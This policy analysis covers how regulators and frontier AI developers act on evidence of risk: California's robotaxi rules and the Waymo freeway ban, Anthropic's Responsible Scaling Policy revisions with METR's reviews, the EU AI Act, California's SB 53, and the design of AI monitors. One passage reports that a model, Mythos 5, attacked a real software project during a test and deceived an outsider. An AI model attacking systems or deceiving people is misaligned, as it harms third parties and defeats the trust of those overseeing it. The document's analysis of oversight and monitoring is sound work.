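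These distances are far too short to show that a car is as safe as a human driver. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year, and Americans drive roughly 3.3 trillion miles, or about 80 million miles per death. A company would need to drive some 250 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its cars' death rate is no higher. That is 5,000 times the distance required of a light vehicle in its first phase.

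Even the bounds in the table are a best case. The company must report its system failures, collisions and hard braking along with its miles, but the mileage requirement doesn't limit how many of these events the car can have. A car that fails every 500 miles can still complete 50,000 miles, and the DMV would have to use its own judgement to refuse the permit. The bounds also assume that the company does not update the car's software during those miles.

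What the rule does well is expose common faults while someone is still behind the wheel. If a fault appears on average once every *M* miles, the chance of seeing it at least once in *m* miles is

1 − e^(−*m*/*M*)

A fault that appears on average every 5,000 miles is almost certain to show up within 50,000. The chance is 39% for a fault that appears every 100,000 miles and 5% for one that appears every million. Testing also provides useful data on events more frequent than crashes. If a car brakes hard once every 1,000 miles, the first phase yields about 50 cases to examine.

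This places a fairly small burden on the company. Ten cars each driving 100 miles a day would finish the first phase in 50 days, before any passengers depend on the service.

A company must also submit a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that its vehicles pose no unreasonable risk. The safety case can cover dangers too rare to appear in 50,000 miles, such as the brakes and their backup failing at the same time. The DMV asks for a description of how the evidence supports the argument instead of the full evidence, which may be too technical and bulky. The DMV can call in outside experts, but an expert who reads only a summary may not notice that a test behind it was weak.

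The rules also deal with old evidence that may no longer apply. A company needs approval to change its operations in any of seven specified ways, including the level of automation and the days of operation. A company testing without drivers must first drive another 25,000 miles with a safety driver for a light vehicle, or 250,000 for a heavy one.

The provisions for heavy vehicles may not last. Teamsters California, a union group, has sued to overturn them, and a candidate for governor promised to reverse them, according to the Teamsters (2026).

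### From a police officer to the regulator

In September 2025, police in San Bruno watched a Waymo car make an illegal U-turn. They could not issue a ticket because the law required a human driver to receive it. A 2024 law had provided for a new document, the *notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance*, but police could not yet use it.

These notices date from 1 July 2026, not 1 January 2026 as the Assembly's paper states. The correct date appears in the California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), a memo to companies that cites the relevant sections of the regulation.

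An officer who sees an apparent traffic violation can tell the car's remote operator that a notice will follow. The officer leaves the notice with the registration papers in the car or gives it to a company representative at the scene. If there was no traffic stop, the officer sends it to the company's address. The company has 72 hours from receipt to send the notice to the DMV, or 24 hours if the officer marked it for priority review because the car's behaviour appeared dangerous.

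The DMV then reviews the incident. It can request video of the traffic stop and data on the car's speed, braking and steering. If the company cannot fix the problem, the DMV may restrict, suspend or revoke its permit, according to a DMV statement quoted by Jacobs in *California just gave police a way to ticket Waymo and other robotaxis*.

The process is weak because it relies on the company to send the DMV evidence against itself. Police do not have to send the DMV a copy of the notice, and according to the Assembly's paper, it is unclear how they could check that the notice had arrived. A company that fails to pass on a notice risks its permit, but the DMV may never find out. Having the police send a copy directly to the DMV would close that gap at very little cost.

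Critics have focused on the lack of a fine. A human driver who breaks the law pays a penalty and can lose their licence after enough violations, while a notice to a company has no set consequence. State senator Dave Cortese said the new rules might not change how companies operate very much in the short term, according to CBS News' *Driverless cars in California can now get traffic tickets*.

DMV spokesperson Jonathan Groveman argued in the Los Angeles Times' *Robotaxis that violate California rules of the road will soon be ticketed* (2026) that a ticket is meant to change a driver's behaviour, and only the manufacturer can change how a self-driving car behaves. Phil Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, also doubts that a fine of a few hundred dollars would matter much to a large company. He sees some merit in the view that keeping a tally of violations is enough to motivate a company,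 but told Rodriguez (2026), in *Driverless cars can now get citations*, "The point is what happens."

The DMV is right not to punish a company automatically for each notice. A notice is an officer's allegation, made before anyone has examined the car's data. The rules for human drivers also wouldn't transfer easily to a fleet. Between 2023 and late 2025, Waymo's cars averaged about 22 million miles a year in California, about as much as 1,900 people who each drive 12,000 miles. If each of those people got one ticket every ten years, together they would get about 190 a year. A fleet that drove just as well would soon exceed any limit designed for one person.

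That is a good reason to count notices per million miles, but not to go without a threshold. Without one, a company that receives 20 notices for the same manoeuvre cannot tell whether the DMV will do nothing or take its cars off the road.

### Waymo loses the freeways

Waymo's cars began carrying passengers on California freeways in November 2025. By then they had driven tens of millions of miles, mostly on other kinds of road. In April and May 2026, some of the cars failed to recognise closed ramps and construction zones in California and Arizona. One couple said their car sped up as it drove through a construction zone with police behind it.

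Waymo paused its freeway service in May, recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June to correct the software, and returned to the freeways in July, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* and Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. In early November, three of its cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. Another Waymo car apparently tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280.

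On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways. The order covers both Waymo's deployment permit and its driverless testing permit, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). The DMV called the cars an imminent hazard because they had repeatedly entered places where people were working. Groveman said the latest incidents came after "prior restrictions and corrective actions" that followed similar incidents on 18 May, according to KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety': California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*. The DMV announced the order on 17 November, six days after it took effect.

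Waymo pointed out that the incidents on Route 101 had caused no injuries or collisions. But the definition of an imminent hazard does not require an injury, and a road worker has little protection from a car at freeway speed. Mistakes by four cars may be enough to justify restricting the whole fleet because Waymo's cars share their driving software. The DMV would learn almost nothing about other human drivers if four of them made these mistakes. But three of Waymo's cars made the same mistake at the same place, so others with the same software would probably have made it too.

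The order was also much narrower than the one against Cruise. Waymo continued to operate on ordinary streets, where it provided more than half a million trips a week across its markets. Under the old rules, the DMV would have had to either suspend a permit for all of Waymo's California service or ask for another voluntary pause. Waymo voluntarily extended the freeway pause to its other American markets, as Potter reported in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

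To return, Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other unusual road situations. By 23 November it had sent a software update to its fleet of about 3,000 cars, but the ban was still in force, according to KJZZ's *Waymo pulled its driverless cars from all U.S. freeways. Here's why* (2026).

In its public statements, the DMV asks for evidence of "effective corrective actions" but doesn't say how much. If the DMV wanted 95% confidence that the cars would wrongly enter fewer than one in 1,000 construction zones, Waymo would need about 3,000 varied encounters without a mistake. The company says it will continue freeway tests with specialists behind the wheel, who could prevent an accident while Waymo collects this evidence. The June recall also delivered a software fix, but the cars wrongly entered a construction zone again within five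 months.

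## How do frontier AI companies and AI laws use behavioural evidence?

California could take Waymo's cars off the freeways because Waymo needs a permit to run them. An AI developer needs no such permit to release a frontier model in California or the European Union. For several years, developers themselves wrote the main rules for how to respond to a worrying test result. Laws now address some of the same issues, but most of them punish developers for failing to keep or share records and leave officials to decide what to do when those records show a problem.

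### If-then commitments

An *if-then commitment* is a developer's promise that if a model reaches a certain dangerous capability, the developer will add specified safeguards or stop until it has them. For example, if a model could significantly help someone with a science degree make a biological weapon, the developer might promise to block such help with filters and protect the model against theft before releasing it. The developer makes the promise before it has a finished model to sell, when it has less to lose by being cautious.

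Anthropic published the first policy of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund on the blog of the research organisation GovAI.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) shows how strict a company's commitments can be. It set capability thresholds for help with weapons and for the automation of AI research. Anthropic had to test a model fully after a fourfold increase in effective compute (a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms) or after six months of accumulated improvements. Testers had to use versions of the model without the safety training that might hide its abilities.

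Anthropic then had to show that the model was unlikely to reach any threshold, or else act as though the model had crossed one. A lack of favourable evidence was enough to make this rule apply, so it was a precondition, although Anthropic described its thresholds as triggers.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, could first approve interim measures such as blocking some answers. If those were not enough, Anthropic would replace the model with a weaker one, or delete its weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) if it could not protect them from theft. It would also pause training any model at least as capable until its security met the required standard.

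However, Anthropic's executives decided whether the evidence was good enough. Williams and Freund also point to a footnote that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor had passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

### When nobody can tell whether a model has crossed the line

In May 2025 Anthropic applied the third level of safeguards in its Responsible Scaling Policy, called ASL-3, to some of its models because it could no longer rule out that they would help novices make chemical or biological weapons. When it announced version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic (2026) said the policy had led it to develop better filters for dangerous questions and answers.

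The same announcement describes what Anthropic calls a "zone of ambiguity". Its models now pass most of the biology tests that are quick to run, so Anthropic cannot argue that the risk is low, but those tests do not show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a trial in a real laboratory to find out, and the results were still ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time the studies finish.

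Anthropic had similar trouble with its thresholds for AI research. In version 2.2, one such threshold was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic (2026) decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but admitted that ruling this out required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later it replaced the threshold.

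### What Anthropic changed in 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by July. The table compares version 2.2 with the last of these revisions, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

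| Subject | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Model helps novices make chemical or biological weapons | ASL-3 safeguards | ASL-3 safeguards or better |
| Model helps expert teams make new weapons | ASL-4 safeguards expected, but not yet defined | At least ASL-3 safeguards, over more uses; stronger protection recommended to the industry |
| Model dramatically speeds up AI research | At least ASL-4 security, against theft by states | Security research, monitoring of AI development, and published risk reports; security against states recommended to the industry |
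| Safeguards are not ready | Interim measures, then withdrawal or a pause in training | No general duty to pause |

Anthropic gave up its promises to provide stronger safeguards later and to stop if it could not, but it did not lower any existing safeguards.

Anthropic still has two duties to delay, and both depend on its competitors. If it has a "highly capable" model and clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it must delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it must delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. Neither duty applies in a close race in which one competitor is careless. A pause under the old policy would have disadvantaged Anthropic most in such a race, and Anthropic thinks a pause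 would also do the most harm then.

Anthropic now relies heavily on a *risk report*, which it must publish every three to six months. The report describes what the models can do, how they might cause a catastrophe, which safeguards are in place and how much risk remains, and it must explain why the benefits justify that risk. It also covers some models that Anthropic uses only internally. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report and decide what to do. If their decision depends heavily on the argument that competitors' models would pose much of the risk anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects most of the board, must also approve the report.

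If a risk report concludes that the risk is high, Anthropic therefore has to explain itself but doesn't have to do anything else. This makes the design advisory inside the company and assurance-only for everyone else.

Anthropic's policy requires external review only if a model is "highly capable" and Anthropic has removed so much from the public report that readers could not judge its conclusions. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can also demand a review, and reviewers need its approval. Reviewers must not have a financial interest in Anthropic. They see an almost complete report and publish their findings, including any disagreement, but the policy does not require Anthropic to act on them.

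### Was it right to drop the pause?

Anthropic gives three reasons for the rewrite: tests could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had not followed with rules of their own, and no company could meet the highest requirements alone. On the last point, it cites the research organisation RAND, which judged that security against the most capable states is "currently not possible". Anthropic also argues that if one developer stops while others continue, the least careful developers will set the pace, and the one that stopped will be less able to do safety research.

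Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, defends it partly by arguing that severe consequences distort the assessments that trigger them. If declaring that a model has crossed a threshold would halt the company, everyone involved is under pressure to find that it has not. Karnofsky does not think Anthropic made unreasonable judgements under the old policy, but he says he felt this pressure. He also thinks public goals work best when they are ambitious but achievable. Staff across the company worked towards one such goal, which was to make it very hard for users to get round the filters on weapons questions. The goal of security against state attackers was so far out of reach that it gave them little guidance about what to do next.

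The argument about distortion is a good one, and evidence from England's ambulance services supports it. But it equally supports having an outside assessor measure the risk. Anthropic, which both measured the risk and bore the consequences, instead kept the measurement and removed most of the consequences. An outside assessor would not have solved the problem of competitors, though, because only a law or an agreement can bind all of them.

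Williams and Freund first reacted negatively to the changes to Anthropic's policy but became more positive as they studied them. Their main worry is that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would also have been a costly and therefore credible warning to governments, and they doubt that a report admitting high risk would have the same effect. Other companies might copy the weaker commitments without the new reports. However, they already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise it would break. They also value the information about internal models, which no other frontier developer provides in such a structured way.

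Their criticisms of the details are easier to act on. Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses what to redact. Without giving up much, it could have promised a minimum number of safety staff, or required the board's approval before releasing models above a certain capability. And if only regulation can solve the problem of competitors, Anthropic should campaign harder for it. Dario Amodei later proposed that regulators should be able to block releases, which is at least a step in that direction.

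In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi judges the policy more harshly: "This is a plan of action, not a set of commitments." That is slightly too strong, because the duty to publish reports and the two duties to delay are commitments. But Anthropic can change the policy whenever its board agrees, so even those commitments bind the company only as long as it wants to keep them.

### What METR made of the risk report

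Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the company's models as of 15 July. Anthropic raised its assessment of misalignment risk, the risk that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, from very low to low. It argues that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities they can use covertly, that severe misalignment across a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that monitoring would probably limit the damage. The report includes a review by Claude, Anthropic's own model, which offers little independence under Koch's proposed ranking of assessors.

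The independent evaluator METR examined this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was low as their best guess, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect the risk if it were higher. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

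An agreement that a model is safe because it cannot do much harm stops applying once a more capable model replaces it, and Anthropic released one in November.

The review was not fully independent. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage. It removed nothing, and the reviewers say their conclusions did not change during Anthropic's check of the text. They expect different terms in future. Earlier in the year, METR (2026) had reviewed two successive versions of a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It also ran a pilot assessment of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Outside review of internal AI use is no longer limited to one company, but it still depends on the companies' consent.

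### Twice as fast, or nearly

A second review by METR, in November, came closer to an actual threshold. Under version 3.4, Anthropic treats AI research as dramatically accelerated if AI capabilities are improving, or look likely to improve, at twice both the rate expected without much help from AI and the fastest sustained rate seen before AI contributed much. It must also be plausible that automated research explains much of the doubling, and further acceleration must seem likely if the trend continues.

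Doubling the rate means making two years of progress in one. Suppose developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and improve their algorithms threefold:

normal progress in one year = 3 × 3 = 9 times

doubled progress in one year = 9 × 9 = 81 times

This is much more demanding than doubling each researcher's output, because twice the work may not produce twice the progress. Anthropic revised the definition in February, April and July 2026, and says it has "proven difficult to operationalize".

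METR studied Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks and interviewed its staff. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, by Chan and Huamani, reports that Anthropic appeared to have made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before October 2025. METR believed that AI explained much of the speedup. However, the finding may hold only for well-specified tasks that software can grade, and the estimate ranged from about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate, as quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

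METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, saying it looked as though Anthropic had crossed it. Anthropic nevertheless decided in November that its new model, Mythos 5.2, had not crossed it. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi argues that Anthropic could not say this with confidence after METR's findings.

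An estimate of about 2, with a range from 1.3 to 3, does not show whether the true figure is above 2, so the outcome depends on the burden of proof. Version 2.2 required a company to treat its model as above the threshold unless it could show the model was below, so evidence this uncertain would probably have counted as a crossing. It does not count as one under version 3.4, where a model crosses the threshold only if Anthropic determines that it has.

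The practical consequences of finding dramatic acceleration also shrank. Under version 2.2, such a finding would have required security against theft by states, which Anthropic does not think it can provide alone. Under version 3.4, it would require external review of a heavily redacted risk report and could trigger the two duties to delay. Karnofsky expected lower stakes to make candour easier. The November decision does not prove him wrong, since the evidence was uncertain and the assessors disagreed. But it shows that outsiders will still suspect a convenient answer when the company that benefits makes the final judgement.

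Redactions made the dispute harder to resolve. METR could say whether Anthropic had removed material, but the cuts included the analysis of what might slow further acceleration. METR also said that some of the findings most important to its conclusions about risk were missing from the public text. Readers therefore cannot fully check the judgement themselves.

### A delay that no rule required

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had postponed the start of its next model's training by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. As an experiment, the company will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable AI. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision.

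Anthropic delayed training nine months after it gave up its promise to pause. No rule prompted the delay. Since April 2026 the company's policy has stated that it may pause whenever it thinks best, and this was such a choice.

That is some evidence that a careful company does not need a binding rule. But a discretionary delay gives outsiders much less to rely on. A pause under version 2.2 would have lasted until Anthropic's security met a standard, whereas the November announcement set a minimum number of weeks. Outsiders also cannot predict from one delay whether Anthropic would delay again if a competitor were about to overtake it.

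### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, has two levels of dangerous capability. A model that reaches "High" needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. An internal safety group reviews the evidence and advises OpenAI's leaders, who decide. Under certain conditions, OpenAI may lower its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This provision is much like the footnote in Anthropic's old policy.

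The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels". The company's tests are meant to warn it before a model reaches one. When a model reaches a level, the company reviews a safety case before general release and, for some levels related to AI research, also before large-scale internal use. The framework presents its security levels largely as recommendations for the whole field.

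Both frameworks tie safeguards to capabilities more explicitly than Anthropic's current policy does, but both leave the decision to the company. They also focus on what a model can do, whereas OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because of its conduct. No published rule specified how much misconduct in tests would require the company to do so.

### One death under the EU AI Act

A law can impose consequences that a company cannot repeal. The European Union's AI Act does this most fully for high-risk systems, which include software that ranks emergency calls. Suppose an ambulance service buys such a system, and it ranks a call about a heart attack as non-urgent. The ambulance arrives late and the patient dies. Assume the software does not also count as a medical device, because other reporting rules would apply if it did.

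| Article | Who must act | What the record sets in motion | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | The provider, which makes the system | The system must log events automatically | Before it goes on sale |
| 26 | The ambulance service, as deployer | It tells the provider and the authorities, and suspends use if it has reason to see a risk | Immediately for a serious incident |
| 20 | The provider | It corrects, withdraws, disables or recalls a system that breaks the rules | Immediately |
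| 73 | The provider | It reports the incident to the national authority and investigates | 10 days for a death, 15 for most other serious incidents |
| 79 | The national authority | It evaluates a system that may present a risk and can order correction, withdrawal or recall | At most 15 working days for the company to comply |

The log is only a starting point. It should show the score that the software gave the call, but perhaps not whether a dispatcher could have changed that score or whether a faster ambulance would have saved the patient. The provider must report the incident once it has established a causal link between the software and the death, or a reasonable likelihood of one. It has 10 days from when it becomes aware of the incident or suspects such a link, so it cannot safely wait for a full investigation. It can send an incomplete report first and add to it later.

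Article 20 requires the provider to correct the system quickly, but until the provider has told the authorities, Article 73 forbids it to alter the system in a way that could affect the later investigation. A sensible provider would therefore preserve a copy of the software and its logs, notify the authorities and then install the fix. In the meantime, the ambulance service can go back to ranking calls by hand if it still has staff trained to do so.

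These rules are binding, but almost all depend on judgement. The ambulance service decides whether it has reason to think the system poses a risk, the provider decides whether the system broke the rules, and the authority decides whether the correction is adequate. Large fines are meant to discourage dishonest judgements. A provider that fails to correct its system, or a deployer that breaches Article 26, can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, usually whichever is higher.

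If the patient died today, however, most of this would not yet apply. In 2026, the EU postponed the duties for this kind of system from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Articles 73 and 79 are in a different part of the Act, but Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, so it will probably have little practical effect before then. An authority may already be able to use Article 79, which covers AI systems that present a risk more generally. Until December 2027, families and regulators would have to rely mainly on older laws on negligence, product safety and health care.

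### The largest models in Europe

The delay did not affect the duties for general-purpose models. Article 55 covers models with "systemic risk", which normally include any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations. Their developers must test them (including with simulated attacks), reduce the risks they find, protect the models against theft, and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026.

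A bad test result has no automatic consequence under Article 55. The Commission can ask for an evaluation, require the developer to reduce the risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model, but it does not have to do any of these. For the most serious decisions, this arrangement is closer to the advisory design than the ambulance software rules are.

A code of practice adds something more like an if-then commitment. Developers that sign it, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, agree to define in advance what level of risk is acceptable and to proceed only if a model meets that standard. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the Act. Anthropic therefore still has a commitment to stop in some cases, even though it retreated from its own promise to pause. Because developers write the standard and assess their own models first, the strength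 of this commitment depends heavily on how closely the AI Office checks both.

### Two Californian bills

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have tied a model's release more closely to its test results. It would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, applies to frontier developers and places its main duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

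| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Test results | No release if there is an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Developer publishes a summary of its risk assessment |
| Safety plan | Developer writes and follows one | Developer writes, publishes and follows one |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | Not required, but the developer discloses its use of outside evaluators |
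| Incident reports | To the attorney general within 72 hours | To the state's emergency office within 15 days; to an authority within 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Penalty | Up to 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30%, for violations that cause harm or imminent danger | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Court order to stop | Available | No specific provision |

SB 1047 would have allowed a penalty of $100 million for a first serious violation, and $300 million for a later one, for a model that took $1 billion of computing power to train. It would also have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk", though that phrase left plenty of room for argument. Newsom objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, whether or not they were used in dangerous settings, and might give the public a false sense of security.

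Under SB 53, a developer can publish an alarming assessment and release the model anyway. It can be fined for failing to publish the required documents, making false statements about catastrophic risk, failing to report an incident, or not following its own safety plan. Like Denmark's law on aviation reports, SB 53 mainly penalises failure to report rather than what the report contains. The state keeps incident reports confidential and will publish only anonymised summaries, which makes reporting less damaging for the developer.

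The fine is small for companies of this size. If reporting an incident would cost a developer $5 million in lost business, a $1 million fine would not make reporting worthwhile, even if the state were certain to discover the incident. Confidentiality and the risk of a scandal probably encourage reporting more than the fine does.

The duty to follow a published plan could in principle turn a company's own if-then commitment into law, but the company can choose what the plan contains. Anthropic meets its legal duties through a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, and keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reports a complaint from Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, that the compliance framework is weaker and contains no binding provisions on internal use of its models. If that description is accurate, Anthropic could break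 a promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy without violating SB 53's requirement that companies follow their plans. A false public statement about its risks could still lead to a penalty.

In July 2026, Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a test. This was probably not a "critical safety incident" under SB 53 or a "serious incident" under the EU's rules, because nobody was hurt, the attack failed, and the model deceived an outsider instead of its developer. SB 1047 might have covered the case, because its broader definition included a model acting on its own without a user's request, if this demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. The public learned the details because the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic published them.

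### The White House accord

The newest American instrument is voluntary. On 29 September 2026 six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?*

Reuters reported on 3 December that the companies must form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The auditors will therefore start before they have a common standard, so their first findings will probably be hard to compare.

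Auditors could still improve the evidence considerably, because they may see records that a company would not publish. That depends on what access they get and whether they can report disagreements. The accord is voluntary, so it gives no one the legal power to stop a release after a bad audit. A company that misses a deadline would risk embarrassment and the administration's displeasure, which may matter a good deal to firms that want government contracts.

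### Where each instrument stands

The classification below is based on the consequences of an unfavourable record. A law can require a record to be produced without requiring anyone to act on its contents. A published finding that no one is required to follow can also determine the outcome if readers treat it as decisive, as the SCHUFA judgment on credit scores showed.

| Instrument | What an unfavourable record leads to | Design |
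|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, version 2.2 | Stronger safeguards, withdrawal or a pause in training | Binding, though the company could rewrite it |
| Anthropic's policy, version 3.4 | An explanation in a risk report, and a delay in two situations that depend on competitors | Advisory inside the company, assurance-only outside it |
| OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks (2025) | Safeguards before release, once the company accepts that a model has reached a threshold | Binding in form, with the company as judge |
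| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Suspension, correction and an incident report, then official measures | Binding triggers that rest on judgement, mostly from December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | An incident report, after which the Commission may act | Binding duty to report, advisory response |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | No release if the risk is unreasonable | Binding precondition |
| SB 53 | Publication or a confidential report | Assurance-only for test results, with fines for missing or false records and for breaking the company's own plan |
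| White House accord | An auditor's finding, with no legal consequence | Assurance-only |

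## How should a binding link from evidence to enforcement be designed?

Most rules for frontier AI leave people to judge how to respond to a bad record. A company that wants a binding rule has to decide in advance how much evidence each response requires, how an agent regains its authority, and what happens when the record is wrong.

The purchasing agent can serve as a worked example. The costs and error rates below are invented, and a real company would have to measure its own. Suppose the agent sends one batch of payments each working day, and a monitor examines the batch before the money leaves. About 1% of batches contain a violation. The monitor raises an alarm for 80% of those and for 5% of proper batches. At 250 batches a year, it would on average catch two violations a year, miss one every two years and raise about 12 false alarms a year.

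### When is a response worth its cost?

The company can make two mistakes. If it acts against a proper batch, it loses *W*, the cost of wrong action. If it lets a violation through, it loses *M*, the cost of a missed violation. Let *p* be the probability, on the evidence so far, that the batch contains a violation. On average, acting costs (1 − *p*) × *W* and doing nothing costs *p* × *M*, so the company should act when

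*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *W*

which rearranges to

*p* > *W* / (*W* + *M*)

Suppose a missed violation costs 50,000. Holding a proper batch for a day costs 2,000 in late fees and staff time, so the company should pause when *p* is above 2,000/52,000, or about 4%. Withdrawing a sound agent and hiring people to replace it costs 500,000, so the company should withdraw the agent only when *p* is above 500,000/550,000, or about 91%.

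After one alarm, the probability of a real violation is

0.01 × 0.8 / (0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.05) = 14%

One alarm is therefore enough to justify the pause, even though six out of seven such alarms are false, but it is far from enough for withdrawal.

The formula assigns no cost to a correct response. This makes little difference for the pause. If the pause costs 2,000 whether or not the batch is in order, the threshold is 2,000/50,000, or exactly 4%. The omission matters much more for withdrawal, because spending 500,000 to prevent a loss of 50,000 is never worthwhile, however certain the company is of a violation. The 91% threshold makes sense only if a real violation would force the company to replace the agent anyway. If the company can fix the cause of the violation, such as a missing notice, withdrawal is the wrong response at any probability.

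The result also depends heavily on the base rate, which is probably the figure the company knows least well. If fewer than about one batch in 400 contained a violation, a single alarm would no longer justify even the pause.

### Combining alarms

Further evidence can support a stronger response. At a base rate of 1%, the odds of a violation are 1 to 99. An alarm multiplies those odds by 16, because it is 16 times as likely for a batch with a violation (80%) as for a proper one (5%). If several monitors examine the same batch and their errors are independent, each further alarm multiplies the odds by another 16.

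| Alarms about one batch | Odds of a violation | Probability | Strongest response it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 16 to 99 | 14% | A one-day pause (needs 4%) |
| Two | 256 to 99 | 72% | A lower payment limit for a month, which costs 20,000 if wrong (needs 29%) |
| Three | 4,096 to 99 | 98% | Withdrawal (needs 91%) |

This is a graded response with a reason for each step. California's 2026 rules for self-driving cars allow similar intermediate restrictions, but attach no numbers to them.

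The absence of an alarm is also evidence. A monitor raises no alarm for 20% of batches with a violation and 95% of proper ones, so the absence of an alarm cuts the odds of a violation to about a fifth of their previous value. If one monitor raises an alarm and a second does not, the probability of a violation falls from 14% to 3.3%, which is slightly too low to justify the pause. A company that buys a second monitor and still pauses after any single alarm will therefore pause too often.

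With three monitors, a simple rule is to act when at least two raise an alarm. For independent errors, the rates become

false alarms: 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.7%

detection: 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 + 0.8³ = 90%

Voting among monitors reduces both missed violations and wrongful pauses, because one mistaken monitor cannot cause or prevent a pause on its own. The combined yearly cost of these errors falls from about 50,000 with one monitor to about 17,000 with three, excluding the cost of the extra monitors.

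Shared errors can remove these benefits. If the three monitors are copies of the same program reading the same files, they will make the same mistakes, and the vote will perform exactly like one monitor. Even a small overlap in errors makes the vote much less reliable. Suppose that 1% of proper batches mislead all three monitors at once, perhaps because all three rely on an outdated spending limit, and that their other errors are independent. If each monitor still has a false alarm rate of 5%, the vote's false alarm rate doubles to 1.5%. The chance that three alarms indicate a real violation falls from 98% to 34%, so withdrawal is no longer a reasonable response to them.

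Monitors are more likely to err independently if they use different information. One could compare the batch with purchase orders, another could read the company's notices, and a third could check the supplier's bank details against an outside register. The company should still count how often they are wrong together. By the rule of three, it would need about 300 proper batches without a joint false alarm to put the joint false alarm rate below 1%. That would take more than a year, and until then the company has little reason to trust the 98%.

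### Rules that need no estimate

Software can block some breaches without a probability estimate. For example, if nobody has allowed an agent to change a supplier's bank details, the software can refuse the attempt. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that works this way, and one of its examples is an agent that audits invoices. The system first applies fixed rules about roles, data, budgets and approvals. Risk estimates can only rank or further restrict the actions that those rules allow, so a low risk score cannot authorise a forbidden action.

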